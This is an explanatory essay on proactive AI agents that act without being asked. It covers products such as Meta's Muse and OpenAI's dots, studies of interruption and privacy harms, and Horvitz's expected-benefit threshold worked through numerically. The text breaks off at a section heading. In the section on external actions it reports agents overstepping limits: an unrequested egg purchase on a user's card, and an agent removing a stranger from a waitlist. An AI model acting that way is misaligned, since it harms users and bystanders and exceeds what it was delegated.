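# The harms of proactive AI agents that act without being asked

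## What it means for an AI agent to act without being asked

A proactive AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that decides for itself whether and when to act for a person, without being prompted for that specific action. An ordinary chatbot responds only when the user sends it a message, but a proactive agent keeps working between conversations. It reads whatever its user has connected to it, such as an inbox or a calendar, and from time to time it sends a message, prepares a document or makes a booking. Any of these actions that the user did not ask for is an unrequested initiative.

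Since before language models, researchers in human-computer interaction have studied mixed-initiative interaction, in which either the person or the system may take the next step. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026), a study of voice agents, notes that research on proactivity only partly overlaps with this older field. Proactive agents fall under the case in which the system acts first.

### Initiative and autonomy

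But acting first is not enough to make a system proactive. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, excludes a kitchen timer because the user's rule fixed the moment in advance and left the timer nothing to choose. Under the survey's definition, a proactive intervention must meet four conditions. First, the system must introduce something that the user's instruction did not already contain, which may be a moment to act, a subgoal, a search for information or a commitment to do something in the outside world. Second, it must have been able to stay silent or do something else. Third, it must choose based on what it believes about the user's aims and the likely consequences. Fourth, its objective must include a benefit that the user would endorse or a benefit to a shared task. Choosing the wording of an answer that the user requested does not count.

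The last condition causes some trouble for a study of harms. An agent that messages people purely to raise its maker's usage figures would fail it, and so would not be "proactive" in this sense. It would be odd for the study to exclude a message because its purpose was bad, which is a reason to use the broader term "unrequested initiative" for agents that meet the condition and those that don't.

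Initiative is also different from autonomy. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) uses "autonomy" to mean an agent's ability to act without supervision, and "proactivity" to mean that it decides whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. An agent can have a lot of one and almost none of the other. Someone who types "book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday" and walks away gives the agent a lot of autonomy but keeps the initiative. If an agent points out, unprompted, that a passport expires before the trip and does nothing further, it has taken the initiative with hardly any autonomy.

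Product marketing tends not to distinguish agents that run on a schedule from agents that decide when to act. Bui and Evangelopoulos, who work at Google Labs, sort coding agents into three levels: reactive agents run when prompted, scheduled agents run on a timetable or a preset trigger, and situation-aware agents watch a stream of events and judge whether anything deserves the developer's attention. They placed four of the five deployed products they compared at the scheduled level and one at the reactive level. In the public documentation, they found no deployed coding agent that estimated how disruptive an interruption would be or treated staying silent as an explicit choice. On this evidence, much of what companies were calling proactive in the spring of 2026 was closer to a scheduled agent than a situation-aware one.

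Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Position* that more autonomy increases an agent's capacity to commit to a course of action without showing that the agent was right to step in. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) uses the term "activation problem" for the question of whether anything should happen now, and in what form. In Ferreira's example, an agent notices within a few minutes that a system at its user's workplace has raised a serious alarm, the family is exchanging messages about something happening at school, and the user has been sitting still for hours. If the agent interrupts three times, it has failed even though it perceived everything correctly. If the family messages had reported a child on the way to hospital, the right order would have been different, but the agent could not have told this from the format of the signals.

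### From an email to an action

The following example shows how an agent gets from a signal to an initiative. Suppose Ruth has given an agent access to her email and calendar. At 10:40 on a Monday, she is writing a grant application when a colleague emails to ask whether Thursday's budget meeting could move to 3:00 p.m. Ruth has a medical appointment that Thursday at 3:30.

The agent first observes. It receives the email and checks the calendar. Most emails call for no help, so much of this step is filtering them out.

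Next, the agent infers a need. It cannot see whether Ruth wants help, so it must estimate this from partial signs. In Tang and colleagues' scheme, it estimates five things: the state of the task (there is a clash), her goals and preferences (she may be happy to move the appointment), how urgent the need is (Thursday is three days off), how interruptible she is (she is writing, so not very), and the longer-term outcomes she would endorse. The last is the hardest to infer from an inbox. For example, Ruth may care about answering her colleagues herself, and her emails might not show it.

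Tang and colleagues treat what the agent is allowed to do as a separate matter. They record permissions in a ledger that changes only when the user verifiably grants or withdraws one. Even if Ruth has approved the last twenty drafts without objection, the agent cannot treat that as permission to write to people in her name.

The agent then has four options. It can stay silent, since Ruth will probably see the email at lunch. It can ask her whether the appointment is movable. It can assist by drafting a reply that proposes two o'clock, which she can send or delete. Or it can act by sending the reply and changing the calendar itself. Waiting has value because the agent can look again at noon, when it may know more and Ruth may be free. Asking is useful only if the answer could change what happens next. If the agent would draft the same reply whatever Ruth said about the appointment, the question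 would take up her attention with no benefit to her, except perhaps a little courtesy.

Even if the agent is 90 per cent sure that Ruth needs help, it still has to choose how to respond, because a clumsy draft or a risky action could leave her worse off than if it had done nothing. Asking is not always safer than assisting, nor assisting safer than acting. A question takes mental effort that a finished job would have spared her, and a ready-made draft nudges her towards an answer she might not have written.

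If the agent does not stay silent, it has to choose when and how to deliver its message. It could alert Ruth to the same draft with a buzz on her phone at 10:41 or a line in a lunchtime summary. Tang and colleagues treat the mode, content and delivery as parts of one action because a good suggestion at a bad moment can do more harm than good.

Last, the agent learns from the response. Ruth may send the draft, rewrite it, delete it or ignore it, and the agent adjusts its estimates. But it gets a response only after it has done something. A false alarm, meaning an initiative she did not want, leaves at least a dismissed notification, whereas there is no record of a missed opportunity, meaning silence when she would have welcomed help. Tang and colleagues call this selective feedback. They warn that an agent rewarded for visible acceptance will increasingly act when people find it easy to say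 yes, and may overlook people it could have helped.

### Four kinds of initiative, and who pays for them

The simplest thing an agent can do without being asked is contact the user. According to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel*, people who link their OpenTable or Ticketmaster accounts to Meta's agent Muse can receive messages about restaurants or concerts that it predicts will interest them, and can book with one click. Each message interrupts the user, who spends seconds reading it and longer getting back to what they were doing.

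Unrequested help can also hurt people's self-respect. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 working adults in the United States to imagine preparing a client presentation. Some read that they had asked for help, and others that it came unrequested. In the AI version, the unrequested help was a pop-up from ChatGPT offering to work on ideas. Unrequested help produced more "self-threat", the feeling that one's competence or independence is in doubt, which made people less willing to accept the help or use the helper again. In a second experiment, with 571 people, there was no significant difference between the AI offering help and waiting for a yes and the AI simply delivering it. Because participants only imagined these situations, the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a real office.

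Interjecting differs from contact because the agent interrupts the conversation or task it is commenting on. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) describes a trial of PEARL, an assistant that gives advice during a computer game. Four of the ten players named its interruptions as a drawback. One complained that it gave the answer before being asked, and another that it commented on every change while the changes were still unfinished. Players rarely objected to the advice itself, and several liked the same explanations when they looked for them. The group was small, but the complaint is specific, and better advice would not have resolved it. The person interrupted loses a train of thought, and sometimes the chance to work out the problem alone. In a meeting or group chat, the other participants are interrupted too.

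When an agent prepares something unseen, it interrupts nobody, and the main harm is to privacy. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reports that OpenAI's agents, called dots, can review connected apps between conversations within a read-only limit. That limit prevents an agent from changing things but doesn't restrict what it finds out. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026), a paper on agents that use idle time to prepare for future requests, warns that such systems could infer sensitive needs or monitor behaviour without clear consent. The risk extends to people who never installed anything. Ruth's colleague wrote to Ruth, and did not agree to have a machine search the message for clues.

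An external action changes something outside the conversation, and it can harm a stranger. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 publicly documented failures in which an AI agent harmed the people using or encountering it. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and the agent bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. He had requested the search but not the purchase, which shows that an agent can also take unrequested actions during a requested task. In another case, an agent testing what it could do with a booking system removed someone with no connection to it or its user from a waitlist. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the person's place.

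Wang and colleagues conclude that the person who delegates a task, the person harmed and the person who has to repair the damage are often different people. In the most common of their 12 types of failure, which accounted for 261 of the 695 cases, the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. The cases are failures that reached the public record, so this count does not measure how often agents overreach in daily use. In 170 of the 261 cases, the user was involved at each step, and many of those concerned things like an unwanted change to a photograph.

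### What a usage log leaves out

Companies mostly judge their products by engagement metrics, such as how many notifications people open, how often they reply, how long their sessions last and how many days they come back. Another is retention, the share of users who still use the product after a given time. If 100 people set up an agent in September and 40 of them still use it in December, its three-month retention is 40 per cent. Companies can also measure a proactive agent's acceptance rate, the share of its initiatives that users open, approve or follow. Software collects all of these metrics automatically, and they are informative because people tend to abandon products that are plainly useless.

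When Ruth's phone buzzes at 10:41, she opens the notification, glances at the draft and taps send. The log records a notification opened within seconds and accepted, which is a success on every count. It doesn't record the minutes she then spends rereading her own paragraph to find out where she was going with it, because she spends them in another program or in her head. If the draft explained the clash by mentioning her medical appointment, she has also told a colleague something she would have kept to herself, and the log still records an acceptance. After some months of this, she may feel that her calendar is no longer quite her own, but the log won't show that either as long as she keeps tapping send.

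These harms can stay hidden without anyone concealing them, because the product's metrics record what happens inside it and much of the damage happens outside. The metrics also miss some benefits. For example, a warning that saves someone from missing a flight may be recorded as a single glance. But an acceptance rate can also look good for reasons unrelated to benefit, and Tang and colleagues name two of them, an easy choice of users and persuasive defaults. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) summarises a research workshop whose contributors wanted evaluations to cover users' agency, trust and wellbeing alongside task performance and engagement.

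### The products of autumn 2026 and the dispute over them

These agents reached the mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta announced Muse on 8 September, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described it as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. The app is free up to a usage limit. Three weeks later OpenAI launched dots, at first only for Pro subscribers, and on 2 December it extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Dots take little effort to set up. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a reporter who describes herself as sceptical about agents, recounts that she tapped through the setup on a phone, began to receive notifications without entering anything else, and was amazed by how good they were.

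People who build and study such agents disagree about when one should take the initiative, and four positions stand out. OpenAI's applications chief Simo makes the builders' case in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, arguing that a good assistant should help before it is asked because chat requires people to know what AI can do and give it specific instructions. A second position, which descends from a decision rule that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz set out in 1999, is that an agent should act only when the expected benefit to the user outweighs the expected drawbacks, including interruption. Critics of the companies suspect that unrequested contact mainly serves to raise engagement figures. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* hinted at this suspicion when it called a 2025 forerunner of these agents "a new feed to scroll". Others, including Ferreira, hold that an agent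 may take the initiative only under authority that the user has granted beforehand and can take back.

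## The case for help that arrives before the request

OpenAI launched Pulse partly because of Simo's objection to chat, that people have to know what AI can do. In *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), OpenAI added that chat leaves the next step to the user every time. Pulse instead researched topics for its users and sent them updates. According to Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025), Simo presented it as an equaliser that would give ordinary people the kind of personal assistant the wealthy have long had. The comparison is useful because someone who employs a good assistant doesn't dictate every task, and would be annoyed if the assistant saw a passport about to expire and waited to be asked.

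Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People forget things, overlook them, or put off tedious jobs until it is too late.
2. People often don't know what an agent could do for them, so they can't ask for it.
3. Asking takes effort even for someone who remembers and knows, because they have to notice the problem, stop what they are doing and explain it.
4. An agent that waits for requests will therefore leave people without help they would have welcomed, and some of them will lose money, time or opportunities.
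5. An agent that can see someone's messages, calendar and purchases can find many of these cases, and its help is worth more than the trouble of receiving and checking it.

If all of this is true, a good assistant should sometimes help before anyone asks.

People forget things and find asking a chore, so an agent that waits to be asked will leave some needs unmet. But even for someone with dozens of unmet needs, a proactive agent could do more harm than good if it kept acting on the wrong ones. The argument for proactive help therefore depends mostly on the claim that the agent can find the right cases without causing much trouble.

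The builders have a fair complaint about how people usually judge these products. Axios answered Simo with a reminder of Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered unwanted help in Microsoft Office, and the line "Nobody wants to be bugged by a bot." People remember Clippy's interruptions, but they can't complain about a missed opportunity they never learned about, so judging agents by complaints makes staying silent look safer than it is.

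### What a dot watches, starts and leaves for approval

OpenAI's dots put this argument into practice. The company's *Introducing dots* describes them as always-on agents "built to handle everything". Each dot has its own cloud computer. The user gives the dot a goal, connects apps and decides what it may do on its own.

A dot can watch whatever its user connects. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, puts the number of compatible apps at more than 4,000. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot also begins with what ChatGPT remembers from earlier conversations. Since 19 November, users in the United States have been able to add fitness data and medical records.

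The company gives examples of what a dot may do without being asked. It may notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or spot a clash at a volunteer event and help rearrange the shifts. It may also use health data to suggest another time for a workout when a meeting gets in the way, or to remind its user about preventive care. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 28 October add that dots can text their users with updates that "may be relevant", initially in a test with Pro subscribers in the United States. A dot can text only its own user.

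Agents need approval mostly for actions. When a dot shops for its user, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) also lists custom rules that users can write and a separate check before a dot acts. Reading data usually requires less approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes permissions as covering both reading from an account and acting through it, but the two can have different defaults. Since September, for example, ChatGPT has by default used newly connected health data when relevant without asking each time, but it still asks before emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70 per cent of Health users had already chosen to allow such use.

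Users can pause a dot at any time, and Ortiz reports that a new activity view lets them monitor, stop or redirect its background work.

Dots first appeared on Pro plans, which cost at least $100 a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that dots need a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help the company learn how people used them. Subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had to wait until December. Business plans now include dots too, and Enterprise customers have them on by default. Users must be adults, and the free plan still doesn't include dots, so any equalising effect is for now limited to people who already pay for ChatGPT.

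### Why nobody asks for the refund

In OpenAI's best example, a dot notices that a TV its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks whether the store refunds the difference, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user gets $300 back and spends perhaps a minute on it.

Users may not ask for help because they don't know there is anything to ask for, and finding out would take too long. Suppose one purchase in 50 drops in price by enough to be worth a claim, and watching the price of each takes ten minutes. A person would spend more than eight hours to find one refund, which is about $36 an hour if the refund is $300 and less than $2 an hour if it is $15. Most sensible people will never look. An agent can check all 50 purchases without taking any of the user's time, and contact them once.

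This is a stronger argument for proactive help than people's forgetfulness. Even a careful person with a perfect memory would have left the refund unclaimed, because looking for it was a poor use of an evening. Proactive help can make such searches worthwhile.

The user could have got the same $300 by giving the agent a standing instruction to tell them if anything they buy gets cheaper while they can still claim a refund. The agent would then be following a rule, much as a kitchen timer does. Builders can answer that hardly anyone would write this rule, because few people know such refunds exist and fewer know that software can claim them. That seems right, but the agent could ask once, during setup, whether to watch the prices of the user's purchases. People's unfamiliarity with refunds doesn't by itself justify giving agents a general licence to look for ways to help.

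### Evidence from programmers

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Mozannar and Zhu (2024) built a chat assistant that offers programmers suggestions without being asked and helps them fit the suggestions into their code. In a controlled test, they studied how the assistant's design affected programmers' productivity and experience. Adding the assistant to the coding environment brought significant benefits, but how much programmers used it and how well it worked depended on its design.

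Timing and frequency seem to be a large part of this. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite a 65-person study by Chen and colleagues from 2025, probably the published version of the same experiment. Preference reached 90 per cent for an assistant that took account of the programmer's current state, against 47 per cent for a persistent variant. The study used signals such as typing and errors to judge which phase of work the programmer was in. Both variants volunteered help, so the gap between them is evidence about how to be proactive, but it doesn't measure how much better either was than an assistant that waits.

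Bui and Evangelopoulos also cite work by Al Awad and colleagues (2025) on a system that delays its code suggestions and adjusts the delay in response to developers' feedback. Over two months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 4.9 to 18.6 per cent, and wasted calls to the model fell by 75 per cent. Even after this big improvement, developers turned down more than four suggestions in five. That may be tolerable in a code editor, where a programmer can ignore a suggestion and keep typing, but few people would put up with a similar ratio in text messages.

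Programming also suits proactive help unusually well. Chen and colleagues point out that the programmer and the assistant share a workspace, which lets the assistant make more relevant suggestions. The assistant can see the code the programmer is looking at, and an error message is good evidence that something has gone wrong. An inbox offers fewer such signals. The gains from these studies are therefore not a reliable estimate of what dots do for a household, particularly since Harari and Amir's office workers were less willing to accept help they hadn't requested.

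### The blank-page argument

In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) most fully develops the premise that people don't know what an agent can do. M.G. Siegler, an investor and blogger who has tested both Muse and dots and likes them, starts from the "blank page" problem of not knowing where to begin. People can now ask an assistant for anything, so they may feel overwhelmed and ask for nothing. Many people arrive with one idea, perhaps from a friend, try it, and are then left with little more than a demo.

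Unprompted messages from an assistant get users started. Siegler credits the start-up Instinct with seeing this early, because its assistant messaged users from the beginning to tell them what it could do. Muse has a feed of ideas for the same purpose, but Siegler considers direct nudges far more powerful.

Siegler's second reason for unprompted contact is that it is the key to "keeping them going", which is a claim about retention. The two reasons overlap, since a person who abandons a useful agent loses its help, but people can also keep using a product that does little for them. The two reasons also lead to different behaviour over time. A new user may need to hear that an agent can claim refunds, but only once or twice. If the purpose is to teach people what the agent can do, such messages should become rarer as they learn, whereas a company that wants to keep its users has no such reason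 to stop sending them.

Siegler does warn that too many messages will annoy people into turning the service off, and that suggestions revealing how much the agent knows may seem creepy and drive them away. Both warnings are about losing users, so heeding them wouldn't protect someone who finds the messages mildly draining but keeps using the service.

An agent can also help users facing a blank page without contacting them. In October OpenAI added a feature to Codex, its coding agent, that predicts the user's next message and shows it in the message box. The user can press Tab to accept the prediction, then edit it before sending. This makes requests easier to phrase and gives users an idea of what the agent can do. The prediction appears only when the user is already in Codex, so it doesn't interrupt them with a phone notification.

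Siegler's own experience supports the builders more directly. The agents have sent reminders to answer messages by a stated deadline and turned up related emails that would have taken many minutes to find by hand. Siegler could have done most of this unaided, but it was tedious enough to put off, sometimes until it was too late. Siegler argues that saving even five minutes on each task adds up quickly. This is a plausible account of how the benefit arises, but the five minutes leave out the time spent on useless messages, and an enthusiast who writes about such products may not count that time at all.

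Siegler argues that language models can now do the work that Clippy and other failed assistants could not. They can do far more of it, but players who tried PEARL often liked its advice and still objected to the interruptions. A more capable model may therefore improve the advice without solving the problem of interruptions.

### Reminders and alerts compared with open-ended suggestions

The argument works well for reminders. If someone has promised a reply by Friday, they have already decided what they want, and the agent only has to track the date. People forget such promises, and someone who has forgotten one can't ask to be reminded of it. If they have already replied, they can easily see that the reminder is mistaken and dismiss it.

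The case for unrequested help is nearly as strong for many alerts. An agent that reports a price drop on a television the user has bought hardly needs to guess at the user's goals, since almost everyone would rather pay less for the same television. Anyone can check whether the price has dropped. If the alert comes after the period for claiming a refund ends, the user loses that money. The number of alerts is also limited, because only so many prices fall and so many meetings clash in a week.

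Several premises of the case for proactive help fail when the agent makes open-ended suggestions, such as a restaurant the user might enjoy, a new project, or a launch video for a side business. The user hasn't forgotten anything, because they never formed the intention. It is hard to say what they would lose if the agent stayed silent, since most people can live happily without hearing about one more restaurant. The agent has to infer what they would like from partial evidence, and there may be no fact that would show it to be wrong. Judging the suggestion may also take longer than asking for help. Someone can request business ideas in one sentence, but needs much longer to decide whether an unexpected plan is any good.

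Suggestions also have no natural limit. An agent runs out of reminders when no replies are overdue, but it can always suggest another restaurant. Only the developer's restraint or the user's settings will keep the number of suggestions down.

The premise that people don't know what to ask for best supports making suggestions. Someone who has never imagined that software could build a website won't ask it to. This is a good reason to show people what it can do, perhaps with a few examples from their own work, but a much weaker reason to keep making suggestions once they have seen this.

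Real initiatives often mix the two. When a dot catches a rise in an internet bill, the higher charge is a fact that most customers would want to know. The dot then looks for a better deal, but which deal is better depends on how much the customer minds changing provider, waiting for an engineer or accepting a slower connection. Similarly, Ruth's meeting and medical appointment on Thursday overlap whatever she prefers, so telling her is easy to defend. Drafting a reply that proposes two o'clock assumes that she wants to keep the appointment and to be the one who asks her colleagues to move.

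## The case for acting only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost

Ruth's agent can't know whether she wants a draft reply. Under Eric Horvitz's rule, it should write one only if, given how likely she is to want it, she can expect to be better off than if the agent had left her alone. People who hold this view agree with the builders that users lose something when an agent stays silent, but they want designers to weigh that loss against the harm of unwanted help.

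### LookOut and the dispute it answered

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) responded to a dispute among researchers who studied how people use computers. One group was enthusiastic about "agents" that would sense what a user was doing and act automatically. The other preferred to improve direct manipulation, in which people operate the things on their screen themselves. Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft, wanted both, arguing that designers shouldn't use a clever agent to patch up a bad program, but that they would miss out on a lot of useful automation if software never did anything until someone clicked.

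Horvitz thought that existing agents guessed badly at people's goals, acted at poor moments and gave users too few ways to steer them. Most of the paper's twelve principles address these faults. An agent should take account of its uncertainty about what the user wants, and should consider waiting until an interruption would be less distracting. It can ask about important uncertainties, but must consider that it may be bothering the user needlessly. Refusing should take little effort, so an offer that the user ignores should disappear on its own. When the agent is unsure of the details, it should do less of the task so that what it does is correct.

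Horvitz tried out these ideas in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. Whenever a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or schedule an appointment. It used a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort messages. The classifier was first trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar.

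LookOut then chose between staying silent, asking the user, and going ahead. If it went ahead, it opened the calendar and filled in as much of the appointment as it could, and the user could correct the entry before saving it. When an email didn't give a clear day, LookOut showed the whole week instead of picking one. Users who wanted no interruptions could have it display only a red check mark when it would otherwise have stepped in.

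To find out when to offer help, the researchers recorded how long people spent on a message before they called up the scheduling feature themselves. The delay rose with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve and levelled off after some seconds. LookOut used this pattern to decide how long to wait, and it could adjust the delay for a particular user based on how they worked. Horvitz wanted it to have the manners of a "courteous butler". If it asked a question and got no answer, it waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then apologised and disappeared.

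LookOut's mistakes did little harm, since the worst it usually did was open an unwanted window. An agent that sends emails or spends money can do much more harm, but the same calculation applies.

### Deriving the threshold

Ruth either wants the help or doesn't, and the agent either acts or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good the outcome is for the user. The following numbers for Ruth's case are only an illustration.

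| | Ruth wants the help | Ruth doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 1 | 0.7 |
| The agent stays silent | 0.4 | 1 |

Call the probability that she wants the help p. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

- Acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.7
- Staying silent: p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1

The comparison is easier to follow as a gain and a loss. When Ruth wants the help, acting leaves her better off by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Call this gain B. When she doesn't want it, acting leaves her worse off by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Call this loss C. Acting is better than silence when the gain, weighted by its probability, exceeds the loss weighted by its own:

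p × B > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives the action threshold:

p* = C / (B + C)

With B = 0.6 and C = 0.3, p* is 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.33, so the agent should act if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Ruth wants the draft. It should therefore sometimes act when she probably doesn't want it. In cases right at the threshold, the agent produces two unwanted drafts for every wanted one, and the gain of 0.6 from the wanted draft equals the two losses of 0.3 from the unwanted ones.

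Now suppose Ruth is writing her grant application, and an unwanted draft would score only 0.1 because it would break her concentration. C rises to 0.9 and p* to 0.9 / 1.5, or 0.60. An agent that puts the chance that she wants the draft at 50 per cent in both cases should therefore offer it while she is sorting her inbox but not while she is writing. Experiments have measured some of the harm that interruptions do. The threshold can also fall, as in Horvitz's example of a user in a hurry, who loses more if wanted help doesn't come.

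C also depends on what the agent does. If sending an email in Ruth's name would harm her nine times as much when she doesn't want it as it would help her when she does, the agent needs to be 90 per cent sure she wants it before sending it. The agent could therefore have enough evidence to show her a draft but not enough to send it.

### Asking and waiting

Horvitz also let the agent ask whether the user wants help. If Ruth wants it, asking might score 0.9, slightly less than acting immediately, because she has to answer first. If she doesn't, asking might score 0.85, because a question is easier to dismiss than a draft. The other utilities stay as they are in the table.

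Compared with silence, a question gains 0.5 if she wants help and loses 0.15 if she doesn't. The threshold between the two is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.5), or 0.23. Compared with a question, acting straight away gains only 0.1 if she wants help and loses 0.15 if she doesn't, so the threshold between them is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.1), or 0.60. The agent should stay silent below 0.23, ask between 0.23 and 0.60, and act above that. (It is a coincidence that 0.60 was also the threshold when Ruth was concentrating.)

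The range of probabilities in which asking is best can shrink quickly. If an unwanted question scores 0.75 instead of 0.85, both thresholds move to 0.33 and the agent does no better by asking at any probability. When a question is nearly as annoying as an unwanted action, the agent should usually either act without asking or do nothing.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same reasoning to language-model agents given vague requests. Before asking a question, their agent compares how much the answer would improve its decision with the mental effort the question would require of the user. They tested it on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, where it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. They criticize existing methods for either relying on fixed confidence thresholds, which developers have to retune for each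 task, or ignoring how much is at stake. Horvitz's rule avoids the second problem because its threshold changes with the stakes.

The basic calculation leaves out the possibility of acting later. Tang and colleagues count this as part of the value of silence, and it can change whether the agent should act now. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Ruth wants the draft. With the utilities in the table, acting now is worth 0.85 and staying silent for good is worth 0.7. But if the agent will know by noon whether she wants it, and a wanted draft is still worth 0.9 then, waiting is worth 0.95. The agent should therefore wait, even though 50 per cent is well above the 33 per cent threshold. That seems right for an email about Thursday's meeting, but waiting would have little value for a flight that leaves in an hour.

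### What happened to the paperclip

Microsoft's researchers had a version of these ideas before Clippy, but the company released Clippy without the most relevant part. Their research, the Lumière project, began in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype for Excel that the researchers showed to Microsoft's Office division in January 1994.

An initial study tested whether people could work out what a user was trying to do and offer advice. Volunteers working on spreadsheet tasks were told that an experimental help system would track them, but human experts in another room were watching their screens and typing the advice. The experts could identify what someone was trying to do, but they found it hard, were typically unsure, and sometimes understood only after a period of confusion.

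The experts' bad advice wasted the volunteers' time. The volunteers knew the system was experimental, but they usually read its suggestions carefully and often tried them even when they were wrong. When the experts then saw someone using a feature they had recommended, they assumed they had guessed right and kept pushing the person in the wrong direction. With practice, they gave less advice and began to phrase it conditionally, with wording like "if you are trying to do x". A modern agent that treats every accepted suggestion as a success could make the experts' original mistake.

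The Lumière prototype used Bayesian models, which update probabilities as evidence comes in. The evidence included searches through several menus, sudden pauses, undone commands and information about the user's skill. From this, the prototype estimated what kind of help the user might need and, separately, how likely they were to want any help at that moment. A small window appeared only when the second probability passed a threshold set by the user, who could adjust it with a "volume control" in the window. According to Horvitz, in *Lumiere Project*, the window didn't take over the keyboard, and if the user ignored it, it vanished with the words "Sorry for the Bother".

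The Office Assistant that shipped with Office 97 in January 1997 covered far more topics but was cruder in other ways. Horvitz and colleagues report that it kept no lasting profile of the user, didn't consider the user's competence and looked at only a few recent actions. It also left out the part that used either the likelihood that someone needed help or expected utility to decide when to offer it. The Bayesian results were available only when a user asked for help. Steven Sinofsky, who had led the Office 97 design team, gives an example in the Microsoft blog post *More about learning from the past*. If someone clicked Print, then Cancel, then Print again, they could click on the Assistant and it would suggest help with printing.

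The Office team used a fairly simple set of rules to make the Assistant appear with unrequested tips. Horvitz recalls that when the researchers heard of this plan, they worried it would distract people. The periodic tips were essentially random, according to Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997). Under the most notorious rule, when a user typed "Dear" and a name and pressed Return, the Assistant remarked that they seemed to be writing a letter.

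The Assistant was probably right that the person was writing a letter. But Horvitz's rule depends on whether the person wanted help, and most people who type "Dear Susan" can write the rest themselves. Even those who accepted help may have gained little. In *042. Clippy*, part of the later memoir *Hardcore Software*, Sinofsky recalls that the software offered them a very complicated set of options, most of which went unused, and calls the letter trigger "the mistake". Four years after the launch, Microsoft (2001) announced that Clippy would be off by default in Office XP, saying the new software was so easy to use that nobody needed it.

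Sinofsky and a Microsoft researcher disagree about why Clippy failed. Sinofsky writes that the hardest part was finding the balance between helpful and annoying, and that the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make. The researcher later blamed the team for not using enough of the research, which hurt Sinofsky. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since the team would have had reason to fall back on simple rules if the model was too weak to predict when help would be welcome.

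Clippy is poor evidence against the expected-benefit rule because the product never calculated whether an interruption was worth it. Its failure also doesn't show that the research version would have succeeded. Even the human experts in the other room found it difficult to tell what people needed.

### The rule in the agents of 2026

Ferreira calls the older work on timing the "sharpest early statement" of the problem of when an agent should act at all, and recent systems keep returning to it. One is PASK, an assistant that follows meetings, lectures and everyday conversations and offers help as they go on. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PASK*, set out its aim as a sum over time, in which each moment contributes

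help − λ × intrusion cost

The first term measures how well the assistance meets a need the user hasn't stated. The intrusion cost covers help that is unnecessary, badly timed or irrelevant. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much intrusion counts against help, and the formula counts later moments less than earlier ones.

Applied to a single moment, this is Horvitz's comparison with C split into two parts. If wanted help is worth 0.6 and unwanted help has an intrusion cost of 0.3, a λ of 1 gives the threshold of 0.33 from Ruth's example, and a λ of 3 gives 0.60. Raising λ therefore has the same effect as turning down Lumière's volume control, except that the developer controls λ.

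PASK's training procedure, however, doesn't set a value for λ. It rewards the model for stepping in at an appropriate time, and another language model scores the proposed help from 1 to 5 on whether it matches the real need, is plausible and is necessary. The trade-off between help and intrusion instead depends on the weights given to these scores and on people's judgements about which moments called for help.

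*PRISM* (2026) separates the chance that the user needs help from the chance that they would accept it. The less certain the need, the more confident the system must be that the user will accept before it offers help. If the penalty is 0.6 for missed help and 0.3 for a false alarm, the required chance of acceptance is 0.33 when the need is certain and 0.50 when the need is only 50 per cent likely. The rule counts a false alarm only when the user would turn the help down, so it gives no penalty for a suggestion that someone accepts and later regrets.

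In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), an agent predicts three things for each available action: whether the task will succeed, how much the interaction will cost and how likely a critical error is. The agent combines these predictions using a utility function fixed beforehand and takes the highest-scoring action. The paper warns that even accurate predictions may miss the small differences in utility that decide which action ranks first. Tang and colleagues use separate weights for interruption, questioning, faulty execution and loss of privacy, and they treat Horvitz's thresholds as one case of a more general result. They don't allow expected benefit, however large, to make up for missing permission.

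### The objection that nobody knows the numbers

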